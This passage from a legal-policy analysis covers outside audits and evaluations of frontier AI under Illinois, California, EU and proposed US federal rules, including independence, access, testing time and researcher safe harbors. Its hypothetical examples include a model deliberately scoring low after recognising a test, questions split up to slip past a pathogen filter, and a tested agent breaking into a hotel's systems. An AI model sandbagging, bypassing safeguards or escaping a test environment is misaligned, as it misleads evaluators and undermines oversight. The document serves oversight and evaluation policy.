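- **Rotation.** The partner who leads an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand the client over after five years.
- **Bans on side services.** An auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial information systems, act as its management or provide certain other services.
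- **A different employer.** At listed companies, a committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so the executives whose work the auditor examines don't control its contract.

European law goes further on rotation and normally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, although countries can allow longer in some cases.

AB 1405 comes closest to this system on side services. Its ban on self-review would stop an auditor from designing Alder's controls and then checking them, though the bill doesn't ban other advice outright. It lets the agency investigate after somebody reports misconduct, but it doesn't provide for routine inspections or auditor rotation. The Illinois act has none of these safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's licensing and oversight of IVOs would come closer to an oversight board, though for a much smaller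 group of developers.

An inspection requirement may be the most valuable missing rule. If inspectors raised the chance of exposure in the example above from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4, the expected cost of a lenient report would rise from $2.5 million to $12.5 million, and leniency would no longer be profitable. A complaint system would be less reliable, because the people most likely to notice a lenient audit work for the auditor or the client. AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees if they report misconduct, but few will risk their jobs over a report that nobody else is likely to read.

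An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a stronger overseer, a state commission that would also have written procedures for suspending auditors or ending their registration, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In a letter, BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the commission's removal and argued that companies' own impact assessments and risk management programmes could promote responsible AI without the concerns that outside audits raise. Those programmes are useful, but an outsider can't tell from them whether a company follows them.

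### Who will write the profession's standards?

The state won't write a complete set of audit standards, so other bodies will have to provide most of them. AB 1405 gives examples of standards that auditors might apply, including those of the International Organization for Standardization, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and accountants' professional bodies. These can help with general matters such as keeping evidence and managing conflicts of interest, but they are less helpful for deciding how many times an evaluator should try to get past Heron's filter.

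The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published its own standard, AEF-1, which is meant to secure a minimum level of access, transparency and independence in outside evaluations. No law discussed here makes AEF-1 binding, but it could become influential because SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to consider standards from AI auditors when it writes the criteria for IVOs.

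The agency must also consider standards from AI developers. Evaluators and developers know the work better than most officials do, but both have an interest in the result. Established evaluators might favour expensive procedures that newcomers can't afford, and developers might favour quick, predictable tests. SB 813 partly guards against this by requiring the agency to consult universities, consumer groups and labour organisations where appropriate.

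A professional standard could settle several of the doubts in Alder's case. It could cap the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer, require individuals to sell their shares before they start, and limit free credits to use in the evaluation. The agency could adopt such rules for California's registered auditors without a new statute. In Illinois, a widely accepted standard might gain force because the act refers to "best practices".

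### Could strict rules leave nobody to do the work?

Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and their organisations often rely on those companies for access, computing power or income. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that even the fairly simple Illinois test will probably narrow the choice of auditors significantly in the short term. Accountants may lack expertise in AI safety, while researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires. The law firm suggests developers consider firms from related fields, such as cybersecurity auditing, which could gain the necessary expertise before 2028.

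Suppose six firms can test Heron for biological risk. Two also advise Alder, one has a leader who owns Alder shares, and one uses credits from Alder for its research. A strict independence rule would exclude those four, and the other two might be fully booked. Under the EU Code, Alder could then go ahead without an external evaluator if it had searched early enough, so a rule meant to make the evaluation more independent would have resulted in no external evaluation. Illinois has no such exception for its compliance audit, so a developer there might have to hire an independent auditor with little relevant experience.

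This is a good argument against only some rules. A ban on fees that depend on the result excludes only firms that insist on such fees. A ban on reviewing one's own work is more restrictive, but a firm can comply by choosing whether to advise a developer or assess it. Requiring developers to change audit firms regularly would be much harder to manage if only a few firms can do the work, but a firm with several qualified people could change the leader of an audit every five years.

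The rule on former employees is harder to judge. California's 12-month wait may be too short to end old loyalties, but a five-year wait would exclude people with recent knowledge of how developers work, in a field where methods change every few months. A firm could let former employees explain a developer's systems to the audit team while leaving the conclusions to others. AB 1405 may not allow this during the first 12 months, because it bars the firm from assigning them "to perform" the audit and doesn't specify whether giving advice counts.

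Legislators could also start with disclosure, as Illinois does for auditors' personal conflicts, and tighten the rules as more assessors enter the market. If Brandt signed Alder's report, readers could discount her conclusions, unless Alder redacted the page about her shares. But they wouldn't know how much to discount them, because they don't know what an auditor without shares would have found. Disclosure is therefore a reasonable substitute for a ban when the conflict is small or no better assessor is available, but a poor one when the lead auditor owns $300,000 in company shares.

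## How much access must an outside evaluator be given?

Even an independent, well-qualified evaluator can miss a danger if the developer gives her too little access. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice agree to let external evaluators test a model in some depth. Illinois gives its auditors a right to see documents but no clear right to test anything.

### From the finished product to the company's files

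Suppose Alder invites an evaluator to study Heron. If she could use only the released product, she could still discover that splitting an alarming question into parts gets dangerous answers past the filter. But she would have to wait until Heron was released, and Alder's limits on customer use might stop her from asking enough questions to measure how often this works.

An evaluator can use a version of Heron with fewer safeguards to find out what the model can answer. If the released version refuses all 200 questions about pathogens, she can't tell whether the model lacks the answers or the safeguards are blocking them. If a version without the filter or refusal training answers 71 per cent correctly, she learns that only the safeguards keep this information from users.

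Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the unguarded Heron scores only 30 per cent on a test of hacking skill. The evaluator reads its reasoning and finds that Heron recognised the test and chose wrong answers to seem harmless. If she had seen only the answers, she would have reported that Heron lacked the skill. But the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so harmless reasoning doesn't prove that a low score is genuine.

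An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also examine the numbers inside Heron as it works (its activations), calculate which small changes would alter its output (using gradients), or train it a little more. Suppose she trains it on a few dozen solved exercises that teach it almost nothing new about hacking, and its score rises from 30 to 65 per cent. Heron probably already had the skill, even if there was no sign of it in its written reasoning.

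Evaluators can learn things from company documents and staff interviews that no test of the model can show. For example, they could learn that a faulty update had disabled Alder's monitoring for three days, or that the executive who approved the release never saw the test results.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat information about a model separately from access to the model itself, since an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of the other. They divide access to the model into three levels:

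- **black-box access**, in which evaluators question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning;
- **grey-box access**, which adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words;
- **white-box access**, which opens the internals fully and lets evaluators retrain the model.

Even grey-box access can make rare behaviour much easier to detect. If Heron has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving one particular dangerous answer, an evaluator who asks 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of never seeing it. If she can see Heron's output probabilities, she can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

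### Why limited access weakens the findings

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that restricting evaluators to black-box access makes their results less rigorous. A 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues builds on that work and uses its three levels of access. Casper co-wrote the 2026 paper too, so it isn't fully independent support for his earlier argument.

Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators with deeper access would miss fewer dangerous abilities, and would also exaggerate fewer, because they could repeat tests and would know more about the model. Some experimental work supports the first point. In a 2025 study by Che and colleagues, which Charnock and colleagues cite, attacks that used access to a model's internal state were more effective and gave more robust results than questions alone. Charnock and colleagues group the study with research on models that anyone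 can download, so the size of the benefit may differ for the closed models that most frontier developers sell.

Outsiders also need information to check a developer's claims. If Alder reports a reassuring score, an evaluator has to know which version of Heron the developer tested, what settings it used and how many runs it left out. To repeat the test, she also needs access to that version after Alder updates the product.

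According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have given outsiders no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether internal safeguards are sufficient. An evaluator with a perfect copy of Heron still could not tell whether Alder's staff would notice if the original tried to evade their controls. Evaluators embedded in the company, on site or remotely, could observe this.

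Not every evaluation needs the deepest access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information might suffice for a minor update or a low-risk model. They recommend grey-box access and substantial information for a significant jump in ability, and would consider white-box access for a dramatic advance or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. This scale is sensible, but someone has to estimate how much a model's abilities have improved before the evaluation can measure the improvement.

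### What the laws grant

| Provision | Access | Does it clearly include testing the model? | Limits the developer may set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, auditor (vetoed) | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | No | None listed in the access clause |
| Illinois act, auditor | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | No | Limits on notes and copies, on-site review, confidentiality |
| EU Code, before release | Adequate access to the model, information, time and computing | Yes | Security measures, protection of confidential information |
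| EU Code, after release | Free access to the most capable version and the least restricted one | Yes | Security measures, a limited delay to publication |
| FRONTIER Act, auditor (bill) | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Not expressly | Much the same as in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems, on request | Not expressly | Reasonable, "narrowly tailored" protocols |

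In California, hiring an auditor is voluntary, so access depends mainly on the contract.

The Code requires the most access to the model itself. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must give external evaluators the same kinds of resources as their own evaluation teams. "As appropriate", these include activations, gradients, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also receive relevant training data, the model's standing instructions (its system prompt), past test results, a sufficient computing budget and engineering help, for instance to find software faults that make a model look less capable than it is.

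The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" are open to interpretation, and the Code doesn't specify when an evaluator needs gradients or when answers are enough. Charnock and colleagues match their three combinations of access and information to three standards the Code uses for what is appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. On their reading, best practice requires only black-box access. But one of the Code's recitals states that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. If both readings are right, an evaluator would usually need grey-box access to a model as new and capable as Heron. The AI Office isn't bound by the researchers' scheme, though, and could settle the question with its own guidance.

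The Code also bars Alder from storing or analysing the questions and answers from an external evaluation without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise, Alder could train Heron to pass that test without removing the underlying danger.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning from both. They must also publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. As with evaluation before release, a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one is exempt. The clause doesn't mention activations, gradients or company documents, so outsiders may see less of a model after release than before it, though more of them may get access.

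The Code lets a signatory either describe the evaluators' access in its own report to the AI Office or have the evaluators describe it to the Office directly. The evaluators' account would be more reliable, because they know what they asked for and didn't get.

### When an auditor may read about a test but not repeat it

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. By "materials" the legislature seems to have meant documents, because the same paragraph lets the developer restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials", though a lawyer might stretch the word to cover Heron itself.

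Suppose Alder's records show that staff attacked the filter 50 times and never got through. Alder writes in its transparency report that Heron's safeguards "reliably prevent" help with biological weapons. The auditor can confirm that the 50 attacks took place, but she suspects that splitting up the questions would get past the filter, and she asks to try it. Alder can refuse, since its framework promised only 50 attacks and she has seen the record of all of them.

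Her best reply is that she must also check whether Alder's public statements are misleading, and that she can't judge the words "reliably prevent" without a test. This might persuade a court if Alder's records were incomplete. The argument is weaker if the records are thorough, because she can then criticise the claim by pointing out how few attacks support it. Alder can agree to a test, and the act makes this easier by not counting access for evaluation as deployment, but it doesn't require Alder to agree.

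Interviews raise a similar problem. The auditor must assess whether senior staff have real authority over safety, which is hard to learn from an organisation chart, but the act mentions only materials and gives her no express right to question anyone. If Alder forbade interviews, she could say so in the part of her report that describes the information she reviewed. If the refusal made a proper audit impossible, Alder would probably also be exposed to the penalty for failing to have the required audit done.

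California's SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to "replicate the testing procedure". But it too gave third parties no right to access the model, so nobody outside the company could have insisted on repeating the tests before release.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, fills part of this gap by adding "personnel" and "systems" to the list for both kinds of outside check. "Systems" could well include Heron. The argument for including it is stronger for an independent verification organization (IVO) than for a compliance auditor, because the IVO has to judge the safeguards themselves. Congress could remove the doubt by naming frontier models in both clauses.

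The bill also requires an IVO's report to describe any material restriction on its access, information or scope of work. If Alder withheld the version of Heron without a filter, federal officials would learn of it from the IVO. The clause on compliance audits lacks this requirement, but a developer that broke the clause's access rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

### Time as a form of access

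An evaluator with the right version of Heron may still reach the wrong conclusion if she has to return it after four days. Suppose Heron scores 44 per cent on the pathogen questions in her first run, below Alder's limit of 60. In the second week, she reads the answers one by one and discovers that her software had cut off the longer ones. When she fixes the fault, the score rises to 71, but if she had had only four days, she would probably have reported 44.

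More time also makes rare failures easier to find. If an expert needs 20 minutes to devise and check each attack on the filter, she can make 24 attempts in an eight-hour day. Suppose 1 attack in 100 succeeds. After four days and 96 attempts, there is a 38 per cent chance that none has succeeded. After 20 days and 480 attempts, that chance is below 1 per cent.

Outside evaluators have often had less than the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, which gives 20 days only as an example and doesn't count every outside test as one of the evaluations it calls for. Charnock and colleagues also note that some recent evaluations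 allowed more time and access to the model's reasoning, but they describe outsiders as typically having days, not weeks.

A week may be enough to run existing tests. It leaves little time to design new ones for an unfamiliar ability, repeat surprising results or investigate why a model failed. An evaluator who finds no danger in that time can report that result, but she has much weaker grounds for concluding that the danger is absent.

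Illinois sets no minimum period for an audit. The FRONTIER Act requires "timely" access, which concerns how soon a developer provides access, not how long the evaluator may keep it. The lack of a minimum period matters less for an IVO, whose assessment would be continuous, than for an auditor who comes once a year.

Longer evaluations can delay a release, and the developer's staff have to answer questions and supervise access throughout. Alder could start the evaluation earlier with an unfinished version of Heron, but the evaluator would then have to check whether the final version behaved differently. A reasonable compromise would be to develop the tests on the early version and reserve the last week or two for running them on the final one.

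### Trade secrets and dangerous knowledge

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Competitors would like to know how Heron works, and an evaluator who tests models for several companies could accidentally pass on what she learned at one of them. Even grey-box access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research from 2024 showing that outsiders can use a model's output probabilities to work out details such as its size.

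The security risks are more serious. An evaluator may know exactly which questions get past the filter, and a criminal who stole her notes could use the same questions. A dishonest evaluator could use the unguarded version to plan a cyberattack. If she could copy Heron's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, she could run it elsewhere without safeguards.

These are better arguments for controlling access than for refusing it. A developer can let an evaluator run some analyses of the internals through a secure connection without giving her the parameters. It can also issue accounts that expire automatically and show each person only what her task requires. For the most sensitive material, it can require her to work in a supervised room. Other industries already use such measures. Some newer tools are less practical. Secure enclaves, for example, are protected computing environments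 that can hide each side's information from the other, but they still require everyone to be online at the same time.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. These voluntary assessments are weak evidence for deep access, because the company usually chooses the terms. We can infer little about the drawbacks of letting outsiders retrain a model from a company's willingness to let them question it.

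The laws rely on similar controls. The Code sets security and confidentiality requirements for evaluators, and its signatories also commit to background checks on contractors who might gain access to a model's unreleased parameters. These checks seem reasonable for that access but would be excessive for someone who only types questions into a secure website.

Illinois lets the developer impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The act doesn't expressly require these protocols to be reasonable. If Alder made the auditor read 3,000 pages on its premises and forbade her to take notes, she would struggle to write the detailed report the act requires. Alder could protect the public just as well by forbidding notes only on the pathogen questions and answers.

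A ban on keeping copies could also conflict with California's requirement that registered auditors keep the evidence behind a covered audit for ten years. An auditor who did one audit for both states would need to settle this with Alder before starting work. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem for IVOs by requiring them to keep the material supporting each report for at least five years, so a developer could hardly ban them from keeping copies.

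The federal bill is also stricter with developers in requiring that any protocol they impose on an IVO be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. But this clause does not list public safety or national security as grounds for a protocol, though the bill's clause on compliance audits does. Read literally, it might not let Alder restrict an IVO's notes on how to grow a pathogen unless those notes were also a business secret. The drafters should add both grounds, because IVOs are likely to handle more dangerous material than compliance auditors do.

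Monitoring evaluators is harder to reconcile with their independence. Alder would like a record of everything an evaluator does with the unguarded Heron, in case she misuses it. But the Code forbids Alder from storing or analysing her test questions without permission. Alder could still record when she logged in and which files she opened. The two could also agree that an outside security firm would keep the questions sealed unless there was evidence of misuse.

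Redaction limits what the public sees once the work is finished, while still letting the outside evaluator see everything she needs, as with the published audit reports in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would also let an IVO put sensitive details in a confidential annex, though the public version would have to describe what was left out and why.

When an evaluator tests a model after release, a signatory to the Code normally can't delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. If an evaluator told Alder on September 1, 2027 that she could bypass the new filter, Alder would have until about October 13 to repair it before she could publish. The Code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, for instance if publication would materially increase the risk. This exception is necessary when Alder can't yet block a bypass method, but companies will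 also be tempted to use it to delay embarrassing findings by calling them dangerous.

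## What legal protection do outside evaluators have?

An evaluator with enough access to find a dangerous flaw can still get into legal trouble over her work. The developer may close her account or sue her. If her report is wrong, people who relied on it may demand compensation. If the model damages another company's computers during her test, that company may hold her responsible. US state laws on frontier models offer her almost no protection, while the EU Code of Practice protects some evaluators from retaliation by the developer.

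### When a developer objects to a test

Suppose Tomas Reyes, a university researcher, pays for an ordinary Heron account and tests the filter by asking about pathogens in dozens of disguised ways. Alder's terms of service forbid customers to bypass safeguards or seek help with weapons, with no exception for research. Reyes can't test the filter without breaking both rules, so Alder could close his account or sue him for breach of contract.

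*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies prohibited much outside evaluation. It identified four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One of them, the image-generation company Midjourney, repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its model had a "visual plagiarism problem". Some researchers respond by studying milder problems, and others prefer models they can download because no company can cut off their access.

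This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely, so the problem may be larger than it appears. But the researchers withheld most details to protect people's anonymity, and outsiders can't check how many suspensions were unjustified. Policies have also changed. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its protection for good-faith testers to academic research on model safety.

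Reyes could also be prosecuted or sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, a US law against accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Alder authorized some use of Heron by giving Reyes an account, but courts haven't settled whether tricking a model goes beyond such authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that someone who may open a file doesn't break this law just by opening it for a forbidden purpose. That helps Reyes, but Alder could reply that its filter closes off part of Heron and that he broke into that part. Longpre and colleagues note that after the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI similarly alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

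In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. Reyes would fit this description well if he found a way to read other customers' conversations, but if he showed that Heron gives advice on pathogens, a prosecutor might not call that a security flaw. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, and Alder could still sue him.

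Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Alder might claim that Heron's software is a copyrighted work and that the filter controls access to it. The claim is weak because Reyes's questions get him different answers but no access to the software, though he still might not want to pay a lawyer to contest it.

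The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201 every three years. An existing exemption protects security research, but only on devices the researcher lawfully acquired or on computers whose operator has authorized the work. Heron runs on Alder's computers, so Reyes would need Alder's permission, which he doesn't have. Another petition sought an exemption for research into bias and similar faults in generative AI. In October 2024 the office recommended against it, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201. Reyes therefore has no exemption, but the office was right that platform control is the more immediate problem, since Alder can close his account without going to court.

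An evaluator Alder has invited runs much less risk, because her contract authorizes the tests. She could lose that protection by going further than the contract allows, for instance by exploring Alder's staff network.

### The case for a researcher safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues want developers to adopt a researcher safe harbor, a public promise not to sue good-faith testers or end their access. Under one, Alder would treat Reyes's research as authorized under computer-misuse law, make no claim against him under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that conflicted with the research. If someone else sued him over the research, Alder would make it known that he had acted in good faith. Alder would also make reasonable efforts not to penalize his account, and would reinstate it if it were suspended by mistake.

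Reyes, in turn, would have to test only the systems Alder had listed, avoid harming users, and stop if he came across their personal data. He would also have to report flaws promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Bommasani and colleagues also argue for a safe harbor, comparing it to the protection that cybersecurity testers already have. They report that more than 350 researchers and advocates called for one in a March 2024 open letter. They add that a way around one model's safeguards often works on others, so a tester who tells only Alder may leave its competitors exposed. In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group proposed standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to every affected company.

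Criminals could try to abuse a safe harbor by calling themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that it would protect only people who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court has months to examine what Reyes did, but it is less convincing for account suspensions. If someone asks Heron how to grow a pathogen, Alder has to decide quickly whether to cut them off, and a virologist's questions may look just like a terrorist's.

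One solution in the 2024 paper is to let universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the researchers' accounts. This would exclude some capable people who have no institution to support them. That seems acceptable for tests involving pathogens, but it would be excessive for tests of whether Heron is biased against older job applicants.

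A safe harbor also gives testers little protection if the company alone decides who qualifies. When Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper, Meta and Anthropic offered security testers some protection but reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge whether a person had acted in good faith. Only governments can protect testers from prosecution, and neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act does so. In some places, it can be a crime to make an image generator produce certain content, even as a test.

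### The Code's promise not to retaliate

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice do make a promise of this kind. In the text from the Future of Life Institute, they agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators over their testing or the publication of their findings. The promise belongs to the rules on giving evaluators free access after a model's release. If one of them embarrassed Alder by publishing a flaw in Heron, Alder could not sue her or close her account over it, as long as she met five conditions:

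- She must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless Alder has expressly allowed it. If her automated questions slow Heron down by accident, she hasn't broken this condition.
- She must not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If Heron shows her a customer's medical record, she may keep only what is necessary, must not pass it on, and must delete it as soon as the law allows.
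- She must not intentionally use her access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security. She can presumably ask Heron how to grow a pathogen, but she can't grow it.
- She must not use her findings to threaten anyone. Demanding $200,000 for her silence would break this condition. Telling Alder that she will publish on a date its disclosure policy permits would not.
- She must follow Alder's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

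These conditions are mostly fair to evaluators. An evaluator won't usually lose the protection over an honest accident, and none of the conditions requires her findings to be correct. The public safety condition is the vaguest. Alder might argue that obtaining working instructions for a weapon is a significant risk, but that reading would remove the protection from the tests for which evaluators need it most. Alder also writes the disclosure procedure and could fill it with burdensome steps.

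However, the promise covers few people. Reyes probably falls outside it, because Alder hasn't selected him as an evaluator. The Code's appendix on evaluation before release contains no equivalent promise, so anyone testing an unreleased model should ask for one in her contract. The promise also doesn't clearly cover commercial retaliation, such as not inviting an evaluator back, which may worry her more than a lawsuit.

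It is also unclear who could enforce the promise, since the clause doesn't name anyone. The AI Office could treat a lawsuit against an evaluator as a failure to follow the Code, which would make it harder for Alder to use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. But this wouldn't reopen her account or pay her lawyer. She isn't a party to the Code, so whether she could rely on it in court would depend on national law. She would have a much stronger case if Alder had repeated the promise in the terms of her access.

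### When a report is wrong

Suppose an evaluator reports that Heron's filter stopped all 500 of her attacks, but a fault in her software had recorded every answer as a refusal. Alder relies on the report and releases Heron. A criminal then uses Heron to make a poison that injures 12 people.

The frontier AI laws would hardly affect the evaluator in this case. SB 1047 would have penalized auditors for deliberate falsehoods, but she was an evaluator who made an honest mistake. The Illinois act penalizes only developers. An auditor could lose her registration under California's AB 1405, but it covers audits of a company's controls, and her evaluation probably wasn't such an audit.

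Alder might also avoid a penalty, because both states exempt false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Neither of them would then be penalized for the false assurance the public received.

Otherwise, general law applies. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue over violations, but it expressly preserves people's rights and remedies under other laws. Alder could sue the evaluator for breach of contract or professional negligence, although a contract may limit the damages. If the limit were the evaluator's $400,000 fee, Alder could recover no more than that, even if withdrawing Heron cost it $30 million.

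Investors who relied on an evaluator's report would have a harder time suing the evaluator for carelessness. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), a case about a financial audit, the California Supreme Court held that auditors generally owe a duty of care only to their clients. Others can still sue for fraud, or for a careless false statement if the auditor meant to influence them in particular.

People who suffer physical injuries may have a better claim. In 1969, a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. But she had bought the shoes because of the seal, whereas the 12 poisoning victims had probably never heard of the evaluator.

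A developer might also sue an evaluator for defamation if she makes its model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that has signed the Code couldn't sue an evaluator covered by its promise. Other evaluators would have to rely on the ordinary defenses to defamation, though California courts can dismiss weak lawsuits over statements on public issues at an early stage.

Making evaluators liable for every mistake would be a poor solution. A firm that earns $400,000 from a test can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and if it couldn't buy insurance, it might stop testing the most dangerous abilities. A penalty for deliberate or reckless falsehoods is easier to justify, because careful evaluators can avoid it. AB 1405 also helps careful auditors by making them list an audit's limitations, since it is harder to accuse an auditor of misleading people about something she said she hadn't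 checked.

### When the test itself causes harm

In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. If an outside firm runs such a test, it can be hard to decide who is responsible, because the developer supplied the model and the firm designed the test.

Suppose Lantern, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is testing the hacking skills of the model Heron on a practice network. Somebody forgets to disconnect the network from the internet, and Heron enters a hotel chain's booking system. The chain loses $6 million to repairs and cancelled bookings.

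Lantern's staff probably haven't committed a crime. The main offenses in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require intent, and the staff meant Heron to attack only the practice network. They would lose that defense if they noticed the break-in and let it continue. The Justice Department's policy might not help them, because it protects only research designed to avoid harm, and a prosecutor could ask why nobody had checked the connection.

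The hotel chain could sue Lantern for negligence. It might also sue Alder for handing over a version of Heron without safeguards. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the chain could lose even if both had been careless. If it won against both and Lantern had only $2 million in savings and insurance, it would try to collect the other $4 million from Alder. Alder and Lantern could agree in advance how to divide such losses, but the chain could still sue either of them.

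The Illinois act probably wouldn't even require Alder to report the break-in. Under the act, loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but $6 million is far below the $1 billion threshold for such a risk. Deceiving the developer can count without any injury, but breaking into a hotel chain doesn't by itself deceive Alder.

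If Heron had entered a hospital's systems instead and a patient had died, Alder would have had to report the incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. The act doesn't require Lantern to tell Alder about an incident. Lantern could report it through the channel that Illinois must open to the public, but wouldn't have to.

The act also doesn't specify who must warn the victim, how thoroughly a tester must isolate a model, or whether the tester needs insurance. If Lantern had been testing a released model under the Code's access rules, Alder couldn't close Lantern's account over the accident alone, because the accident wouldn't break the conditions about intentional conduct. But the Code doesn't make clear whether demanding that Lantern pay part of the $6 million would count as retaliation.

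Legislators could deal with the most urgent problems without deciding who pays. They could require that anyone testing a model's hacking ability isolate the model, monitor the test, and tell the developer and any victim within a day if something goes wrong.

### Who can report wrongdoing safely

Evaluators may also learn things that a developer wants to hide. Suppose an evaluator finds out that Alder skipped a promised test and then claimed to have run it, but her contract forbids her to tell anyone outside the company.

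California's SB 53 wouldn't protect an outside evaluator, because the legislature removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower rules before the final vote. The Illinois act is less clear. It defines a "covered employee" as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but doesn't specify whose employee. Read literally, the definition could include an evaluation firm's staff, and a developer then couldn't use a contract to stop them from reporting to the state. But developers must also notify covered employees of their rights, for instance by posting notices in the developers' own workplaces, which suggests that the legislature meant the developer's staff. A self-employed evaluator isn't an employee on either reading.

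Covered employees may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. The act doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper. Bommasani and colleagues found that many whistleblower laws cover illegal acts but may not cover a company's violation of its own safety policy. The act avoids this weakness because a large developer in Illinois that violates its own framework also breaks the law.

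A drafting mistake could expose these employees, however, by leaving their reports open to public records requests. The act exempts employee reports made under "Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court might correct the mistake, but the legislature should fix it before anyone has to rely on the exemption.

Under the text of AB 1405 from CalMatters, a registered auditor may not stop its employees from reporting its violations of the act to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the register's complaint system, or retaliate against employees who do. The same rule applies to accounting firms.

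The protection covers reports about the auditor but not about its client. The act would protect a junior auditor who reported that her boss had deleted a finding from the audit of Alder. If she reported that Alder had lied to the state, she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which prohibits retaliation by her employer but not by Alder.

EU law goes further. The Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors and the people who work for those contractors, and the AI Act extends it to reports of violations of the Act. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter said this protection still had gaps. They asked the AI Office to create a dedicated channel for anonymous reports, and it opened one in November 2025.

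Bommasani and colleagues point out that protecting contractors may require developers to add reporting channels and legal procedures. That burden is a fair reason not to make Alder run a hotline for every outside tester. But it doesn't justify letting Alder's contracts forbid those testers from telling the attorney general that the company has broken the law, because California and Illinois could ban such clauses without requiring developers to set up anything new.

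## Are there enough evaluators, and can their tests bear the legal weight?

Good rules on independence and access achieve little if evaluators don't have time to do the work, or if their tests can't resolve the legal question. At the end of 2026, a few small organisations do most of the published outside testing of frontier models. Most of that work has been voluntary, and the developer has usually helped decide what to test.

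### Who can do the work

METR, the nonprofit whose staff member told California's Senate about "soft pressure" from the laboratories, is one of the best-known evaluators. In late November 2026, its website listed 25 technical staff, seven operations staff, and a few leaders and policy specialists. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models free of charge. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. It has run pilot risk assessments with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

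The same few organizations keep appearing as outside evaluators. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its independent testers, along with the US and UK government institutes. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks.

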